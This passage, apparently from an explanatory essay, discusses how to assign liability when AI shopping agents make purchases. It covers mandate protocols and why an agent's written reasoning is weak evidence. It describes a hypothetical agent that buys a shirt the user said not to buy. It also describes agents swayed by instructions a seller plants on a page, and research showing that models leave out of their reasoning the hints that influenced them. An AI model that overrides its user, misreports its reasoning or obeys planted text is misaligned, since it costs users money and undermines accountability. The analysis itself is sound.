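In Luitel's example, there would be no mandate because the user never approved a purchase. A shop that accepted agents' orders only through the protocol would refuse the order. But if the agent used a saved card at an ordinary checkout, as a person would, the sale would not involve the protocol. A missing mandate would then prove little, because most purchases made by people would not have one either.

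The signatures also don't determine who pays. Two companies can agree on every fact in the record and still disagree about whether the user, the bank or the AI company should bear the loss. The protocol will make the most difference where the rules already depend on those facts, as European rules depend on whether the payer consented.

### The agent's own explanation

An agent's log may also contain the model's written reasoning, which can look like an admission of fault. In the shirt case, the log might include "The user said not to buy, but only one is left in this size, so I will order it now." This would appear to prove that the agent understood the instruction and overrode it.

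A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can leave out what influenced the model's decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the questions weren't about shopping. But a shopping agent could similarly be swayed by text a seller planted and write only that the shirt had good reviews.

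The AI company also controls this evidence. Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, and a company that keeps the full text can choose which parts to produce unless a court orders it to disclose the rest. Rewarding companies whose models write the most flattering explanations would be unwise.

A bank or court can settle many disputes over whether the user allowed a purchase by checking the user's instruction, any later approval and the order. If the model writes that "the user approved this earlier" but the records show no approval, the model's statement is not evidence that the user approved the purchase.

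The agent's reasoning is more useful when companies argue about why the agent went wrong, because it can suggest what to investigate. If it mentions an instruction on a seller's page, an investigator can check a saved copy of the page for it. They could then run the task many times with and without the planted text, much as an auditor could test for steering by switching commissions on and off.

Such a test requires the AI company to have preserved the original page, the same version of the model and the same settings. The test could well be worthwhile after a $50,000 transfer, but nobody is likely to run it for a $28 shirt. In that case, whoever the rules make responsible when the cause is unknown will usually pay.
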